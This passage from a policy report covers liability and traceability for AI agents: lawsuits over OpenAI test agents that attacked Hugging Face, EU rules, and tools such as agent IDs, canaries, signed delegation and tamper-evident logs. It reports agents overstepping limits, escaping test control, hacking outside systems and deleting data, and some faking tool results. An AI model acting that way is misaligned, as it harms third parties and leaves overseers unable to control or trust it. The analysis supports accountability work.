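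That may largely answer Schneier's question about why nobody has charged OpenAI. A company normally has a guilty state of mind only through its staff. Just Security, a law and policy publication, explains that acting "knowingly" usually means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal. OpenAI's staff knew before July 7 that agents in the test had attacked the company's own systems, but there is no public evidence that anybody knew agents were entering Hugging Face. Restarting the test might have been reckless, but recklessness is a different state of mind from knowledge. The law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

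The user's permission may not be enough to make an agent's access to an account lawful. In March 2026 a US court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into people's Amazon accounts. Those people had asked it to, but Amazon had not agreed. The case had reached a federal appeals court by June, according to PYMNTS.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI test other routes to liability. In one, filed in September 2026, a legal nonprofit called LASST sued under California's unfair competition law, arguing that OpenAI had broken the state's computer crime statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. The law prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from claiming as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

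AB 316, which adds section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code, still lets defendants raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. In the storage case, the deployer couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent's independent choice, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen this kind of loss or that the manager was mostly at fault.

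AB 316 also does not establish the knowledge that the computer crime statute requires, so LASST would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the agents to do so. The agents did not attack LASST, so it also has to show that the incident injured it in some other way. It cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but was not acting. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

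California's case avoids some of these problems. The state sued on November 16, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). A public nuisance claim is about endangering the public, so the state doesn't need to be a victim of the hack. The state is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces.

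The state says the attack was foreseeable. According to its complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If many of those cases came before July, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect another, even if it could not have guessed the target. OpenAI's reply could also hurt it, because if every lab has this problem, every lab should expect it.

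### Europe's new rules for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. A model's developer can be liable as a component manufacturer. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

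Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court also presumes them if the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. Under the Directive's recitals, claimants need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make their case hard to prove.

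This would help somebody who can show that an agent destroyed their data but not why. The customers in the storage case might still get nothing, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive covers lost data only if nobody used them for professional purposes. A parent whose personal agent deletes the family photographs could claim, unlike a business that loses its customer database.

A manufacturer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless a member state has removed this defence. If an agent finds a destructive method that no one has seen before, the developer has a good argument when the defect is defined as that particular method. The argument is weaker when the defect is defined as a general tendency to take irreversible steps without checking, because developers have known about that tendency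 for years. Courts will have to decide how specifically to describe a defect, much as philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be.

If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the Directive makes them jointly liable, so a consumer doesn't have to work out whether the model or the product built around it contributed more. A manufacturer owes the victim no less because a third party helped cause the damage, but it may owe less if the victim was partly at fault.

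A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sued for negligence instead. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and let them presume that a defendant's fault had led an AI system to act as it did. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

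To benefit from that presumption, a claimant had to prove that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's behavior, and that this behavior had caused the damage. If a customer proved that the deployer had skipped a legally required human check and that the agent's command had destroyed the records, the court could presume that the missing check led to the command, without 80 reruns to establish it. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

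The withdrawn proposal also covered claims by businesses and claims against careless deployers and users, which the Product Liability Directive mostly leaves to national law. It would not have made anyone liable without fault, so it would not have helped the claimant in the version of the storage case where nobody was careless.

### Does a research exemption cover the escaped agents?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess and limit the dangers those models pose. The European Commission considers that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents. It can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of yearly sales, but the money would not go to victims.

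In October 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

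Some lawyers think the Act does not apply because the agents were taking part in tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market or go into service. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason.

A company's own use of a system may count as putting it into service. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. This argument would help the Commission if OpenAI was already using the research model for ordinary work, but less if OpenAI was only testing it. Article 2(8) also says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached the real world, but OpenAI had meant to keep them out of it, so a court might not call this real-world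 testing.

The exemption looks weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents involved. If that model was already on the EU market in July, the tests did not come before its release. Bloomberg's sources also argued that the incidents could show that risk assessment failed during internal research. This seems to be the Commission's strongest argument if it can tie the failure to a model already on the market. Without that link, the Commission would be using a duty under the Act to regulate work that the Act excludes.

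### Should developers, deployers or users pay?

Developers can prevent the most harm with a single change. If a model tends to delete data without checking, its developer can retrain it once, while ten thousand deployers would each have to discover the problem and work around it. Developers also know more about how their models fail. Yet *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important liability gaps remain, especially for developers. One argument against holding developers liable is that they can't see what access each customer gives an agent or whether the customer keeps backups. The Chamber also warns in the Tesla case that making manufacturers pay for obvious human error would act as an "innovation tax".

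Deployers choose the job, the tools and the permissions, and they profit from the work. Victims also know who the deployer is. The storage company's customers know which company they gave their records to, though they have probably never heard of the model's developer. A deployer can then seek compensation from the developer more easily than a hundred separate customers could. This works badly if the deployer is a small business that had to accept a contract in which the developer promised almost nothing.

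There is a good case for making users pay when they knew something that nobody else could. The manager could find out which volumes mattered, and a user who hints at a crime shouldn't escape liability because the hint was vague. Users who were never liable would also have less reason to give careful instructions. But a user who only approves requests has little control. That user is already a moral crumple zone, taking blame for what the system does, and liability would make them bear the financial loss too.

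These positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. A court could let customers collect the whole loss from either company, then divide the loss between the companies according to what each could have prevented. Customers would be paid before the companies resolved their dispute over the trace.

People also disagree about whether anyone should have to pay without being at fault. In the careful storage case, a fault rule leaves the whole loss with the customers, who had no say in using the agent. It can also encourage too much use of agents, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 about risky activities in general. Suppose a company saves $20 each time an agent tidies its storage, but even with every reasonable precaution, each run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying $500,000 worth of other people's data, an average loss of $50. The company would keep running the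 agent under a fault rule, because it wouldn't pay for the accidents, but would stop under strict liability, because it would then pay more for accidents on average than it saves.

Defenders of fault-based liability can answer with the same arithmetic. If the alternative is a human administrator who blamelessly destroys the data once in 5,000 jobs, the average loss is $100 per job. A company that had to pay for an agent's blameless accidents but not a human's might choose the human and put more data at risk. So strict liability for agents makes more sense where they add a risk that people would not have created, as in OpenAI's tests, than where they do an existing job more safely.

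Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain propose a liability rule that depends on how risky a system is and whether someone can be held responsible for it. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how they adapt medieval English law on animals. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its mistakes. An AI that controls a vehicle is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Freely copied models are like foxes, with no single owner to hold responsible, and dangerous systems beyond anyone's control are like wolves. Farrar gives the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents were closer to escaped pit bulls because they had an identifiable owner that could pay.

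Strict liability is also a weaker deterrent for companies that couldn't pay for the damage they might cause. A start-up with $1 million can't pay for a $50 million accident, so liability beyond the first million gives it no financial reason to take more care. Compulsory insurance would give victims a better chance of payment and make the start-up bear more of the risk through its premium. Insurers could also demand backups or limits on what an agent may delete. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for combining strict liability with compulsory insurance, and for punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of an accident too large to insure.

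AI accidents are hard to insure because insurers have few past losses from which to set a price. Insurers also rely on accidents happening mostly independently, as car crashes do, but one bad update to a model could cause ten thousand companies to lose data in the same week. The US Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Its solution, the Price-Anderson Act, now requires reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, while capping their total liability. A similar scheme could pay the victims of an AI accident without years of argument over each party's share of the blame, but the cap would leave developers with less to lose from the worst accidents.

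## What records and rules make responsibility traceable?

Courts and insurers can divide a loss only after somebody has found out what happened. An investigator usually needs to know whose agent was involved, what it was authorised to do, what information it received, what it did, and which human made each decision. After the attack on Hugging Face, the missing fact was whose agents had carried it out. In the storage case, everyone knows whose agent it was, but they disagree about who authorised the deletion.

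### Whose agent was it?

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose a way to trace an AI agent to a person or company. An agent ID would identify one running instance of the agent, with its own user, memory and tools. A separate step, identity binding, would link that instance to the person or company. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

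If the supervising agent in the storage case starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's ID can point back to the supervisor's. The cloud provider, which sees only a deletion command from an unfamiliar program, could then trace the command to the manager's company. The ID would not show what anyone had told the agent to do, and someone could steal it and use it.

An ID can also carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use, but these are only as reliable as their issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't.

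IDs help only if other people recognise and ask for them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require every agent to register. Someone dealing with a misbehaving agent puts a distinctive phrase, called a canary, in text the agent will read. The company that runs the model then searches its records for the session containing the canary. An attacker could filter out odd phrases, so the paper also describes canaries built into the meaning of the text, which survive paraphrasing and are hard to remove without making the agent worse at its task.

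If Hugging Face had left a canary for its intruder and asked the large AI companies to look for it, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner. But OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

### A signed chain of delegation

Knowing whose agent acted doesn't establish what it was allowed to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that agents carry signed proof of who gave them which permissions. Their proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols that let people log in to a website through another account or give a calendar app access to their flight bookings.

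The proof relies on digital signatures. Someone signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that secret key and that nobody has changed the message since.

In the storage case, the chain could work like this:

1. The manager logs in, and an identity provider issues a token (a small signed file) stating who the manager is.
2. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
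3. The manager signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It lets the agent list every volume but delete only those in the test project, and it expires on Friday evening.
4. The supervising agent passes some of this authority to the sub-agent. The sub-agent replies with its own reading of the limits, "delete volumes 3 and 4 only", which the supervisor approves and logs.
5. The sub-agent tries to delete volume 7, which holds the customer records. The cloud provider checks the signatures, the expiry date and the limits, and refuses.

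If the records disappeared anyway, the tokens would tell the investigator where to look next:

| What the investigator finds | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|
| The manager's token covers volume 7 | The manager granted too much, or software misread what the manager wanted |
| The sub-agent's limits are wider than the manager's token | The deployer's software let an agent pass on powers it didn't have |
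| Every token excludes volume 7 | The cloud provider didn't check them |
| There is no token, only the manager's password | Somebody or something acted as the manager, and the log can't show who |

The last row describes a common situation. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards institute, warns that people often share their own passwords with agents. The log then records the agent's actions as the person's. Signatures have a similar weakness because they prove which key was used, but not who used it. If the agent can access the manager's secret key, it can sign its own permission.

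The first row is harder to deal with. South and colleagues think ordinary language is too imprecise to enforce by itself, so they suggest that an AI turn the manager's instruction into exact permissions for the manager to review. "Clean up unused storage" might become "delete any volume that nobody has opened for 90 days", which the manager could at least question. But people may miss subtle errors in the translation, and longer lists of permissions are harder to check. Permissions also go out of date. The 90-day rule was harmless in March but became destructive after a colleague moved the customer records.

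Signed delegation could also matter in court, because agency law can bind a company to acts that its agent only appeared to have authority for. With a token, the cloud provider can check the agent's authority instead of relying on appearances.

However, *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that delegation tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not the rest of the run. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority again at each transaction and then issuing a single-use permission. Google's protocol for payments by agents similarly uses a signed mandate tied to the transaction's contents. Repeated checks would catch an agent whose permission had been withdrawn, but they wouldn't have helped in the careful version of the storage case, where the agent had permission to move the records and the move itself was the mistake.

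### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

To find out what the agent saw and did, an investigator needs its trace and some assurance that nobody has altered it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what each entry should contain according to compliance guides: the agent's identity, the human who authorised it, the data it accessed, the operation, the result of any policy check, and the time. Software should write each entry when the event happens rather than reconstruct it afterwards.

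*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for developers to record the agent's inputs, the plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. If the log also linked the agent's saved note to the session in which the agent wrote it, the investigator could trace the note to the analyst's remark about volumes marked "old".

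The usual way to reveal tampering is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Changing one letter in entry 40 of a log changes that entry's fingerprint and every later one. But a company that holds the whole log can edit entry 40 and recalculate the fingerprints, so somebody else has to keep a fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its logs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily rewrite. A company could also send its latest fingerprint to its insurer every ten minutes. The company could then rewrite at most the last ten minutes without being caught, and the insurer would not have to see any entries.

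According to *Auditable Agents*, checking and recording an action before it runs adds less than ten milliseconds. For 10,000 actions, that is under 100 seconds, a small delay in a run of several hours.

A hash chain shows whether anybody changed an entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was recorded. Some of OpenAI's agents made tool calls return false results, which a hash chain would have preserved. A hash chain also can't recover events that the logging software never recorded. That software should therefore run where the agent can't reach it.

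When agents from several companies work together, each company may hold only part of the record of what the agents did. The *Singapore Consensus* makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping that record coherent. In the storage case, the operator is probably the deployer.

Code needs its own label because it can outlast the run. If the nightly script had carried a note that an agent wrote it in March, with a link to the session, whoever investigated the loss in December could have gone straight to the right trace. But a label such as Agent Trace's doesn't show who chose the 90-day rule or who reviewed it. If a person later edits one line and introduces a fault, the label may still point to the AI. In discussing how to attach identities to agents, Chan and colleagues note that people can strip metadata and may be able to remove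 watermarks. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a human wrote the code.

### Deciding who is responsible before anything goes wrong

If nobody was assigned to check the backups, no log can show who failed to do it. IMDA recommends dividing the duties before deployment and gives the example of PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft internal reports. There, a named owner is accountable for whether the task suits an agent. A risk team advises on controls, the team that built the system monitors it, and the people who use a draft have to check it first.

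IMDA also wants each agent's identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It says users should not be able to give an agent powers they lack themselves, and that powers should expire and generally not be transferable. The limit on transfer is hard to combine with sub-agents, which need some authority to do anything. South and colleagues propose passing on a narrower set of powers, which seems more practical. IMDA accepts that current identity systems do not easily handle agents that start sub-agents or work for several people with different permissions.

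Limits on an agent's authority work best when the person setting them can understand them. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director signs a new authorisation before each monthly payroll run. It sets which employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total the agent can transfer. The director can judge whether that total is reasonable without predicting the agent's steps.

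Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. An agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent isn't used for the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

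Sorting actions by risk depends on knowing what they will do. This scheme would surely prohibit deleting the only copy of the customer records. But moving them to cheaper storage might look reversible and pass with little review, even though that is how the company lost them in the careful version.

Naming an owner can also create a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. This happens when the owner can't narrow the agent's permissions, stop a run or refuse a deployment. If the owner's bonus depends on the saving, somebody else should approve the deletions, a practice security standards call separation of duties.

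### Control or only a signature?

Chan and colleagues suggest that recording a user's explicit approval could make it easier to assess responsibility for a harmful action. NIST warns that asking for approval too often can undermine accountability, because users may start approving out of habit.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping, but both are ambiguous. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Very short response times are stronger evidence. A manager who approved 300 commands in ten minutes spent an average of two seconds on each and can't have understood many of them.

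A more direct test is to occasionally insert a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If a company's own reviewers did as badly as the paid testers, the company would have little basis for presenting their approval as a safeguard.

The record of an approval should include what the screen showed, how long the reviewer looked at it and how many other requests they had handled that day. The investigator should ask whether the reviewer could have refused without getting into trouble. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason, which would leave better evidence of what the reviewer understood. Writing a reason would also take longer, so the requirement suits a few important decisions rather than hundreds of commands.

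Approving an agent's work can still establish who owes an explanation, even when the approver had no real control over it. Someone who freely takes on the job of signing for the work has no grounds to object when customers ask about it. But if that person had no realistic way to spot a danger in the work, the signature is weak evidence that they deserve blame.

### What the rules require in late 2026

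The United States has no finished standard for agent identity. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's ideas for a project. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST has published a summary of the comments but is still asking for more, according to the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Singapore's framework is more detailed, but it is guidance rather than law.

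The EU has binding rules on logs, but they don't apply yet. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for many of these systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

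Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to a legal requirement that the role be achievable. Deployers must also keep any logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers, the companies that supply the systems.

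An agent that tidies a company's storage probably isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it. Even if they did, six months might be too short, because the company could have deleted the March trace in September, three months before the nightly script destroyed the records.

Incident reporting covers even fewer cases. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

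The legal threshold for a critical incident is high. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists catastrophic risks that materialise and a loss of control that kills or injures someone among the qualifying incidents. Losing one company's customer records meets neither criterion. New York's definition, as IRMI quotes it, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could dispute whether a similar attack would count.

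Incident reports may contain little information about responsibility. New York requires them to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. The list omits who set the agent's task, what permissions the agent had and who approved them. In California, the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and companies may remove trade secrets from the versions that legislators and the governor see, as CalMatters (2025) reports. The state will start publishing its own report on these incidents in 2027.

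### Surveillance, privacy and missing records

Keeping these records also means monitoring employees. A full log contains what each employee asked for, how long they considered each approval and how often they overruled the agent. IMDA suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions are unusual. This might reveal somebody who approves everything, but it could also single out the one careful person who keeps refusing. The EU's rules will require employers to tell workers before using high-risk AI on them, but this doesn't limit what a manager does with the logs. A company could publish approval figures only for whole teams and open individual records only after an incident.

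South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could track which services each person's agents use. They suggest credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs, such as that an agent may delete test volumes, without revealing the manager's name. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and put some people in danger, so not every agent should be tied to an identity. Letting an intermediary hold the names would reduce these risks, but people would still have to agree on who may ask for a name and when.

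Another objection is that the companies under suspicion often hold the evidence. The EU's logging duties apply to logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and both may be defendants after an accident. If somebody else has kept fingerprints of the logs, the companies can't secretly edit them, but they can still lose them or refuse to hand them over. Preventing that takes a legal penalty, such as the presumption of a defect under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Victims can also keep their own records, as Hugging Face did.

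Open-weight agents, which run on models that anyone can download, are the hardest to trace. When people run these agents on their own computers, no intermediary can monitor them. The owner can leave out the ID and delete the log, and there is no vendor who could search for a canary.

The best reply is to put the checks on the services that agents use. A cloud provider that refuses any deletion without valid authorisation doesn't need to know which model sent the command. Such checks wouldn't stop an agent with stolen credentials, and they can't protect services that have to accept messages from strangers. For those cases, Chan and colleagues propose collecting incident reports from the people and agents affected. They admit that someone who dealt only with an anonymous agent may have little information that would help identify its owner.
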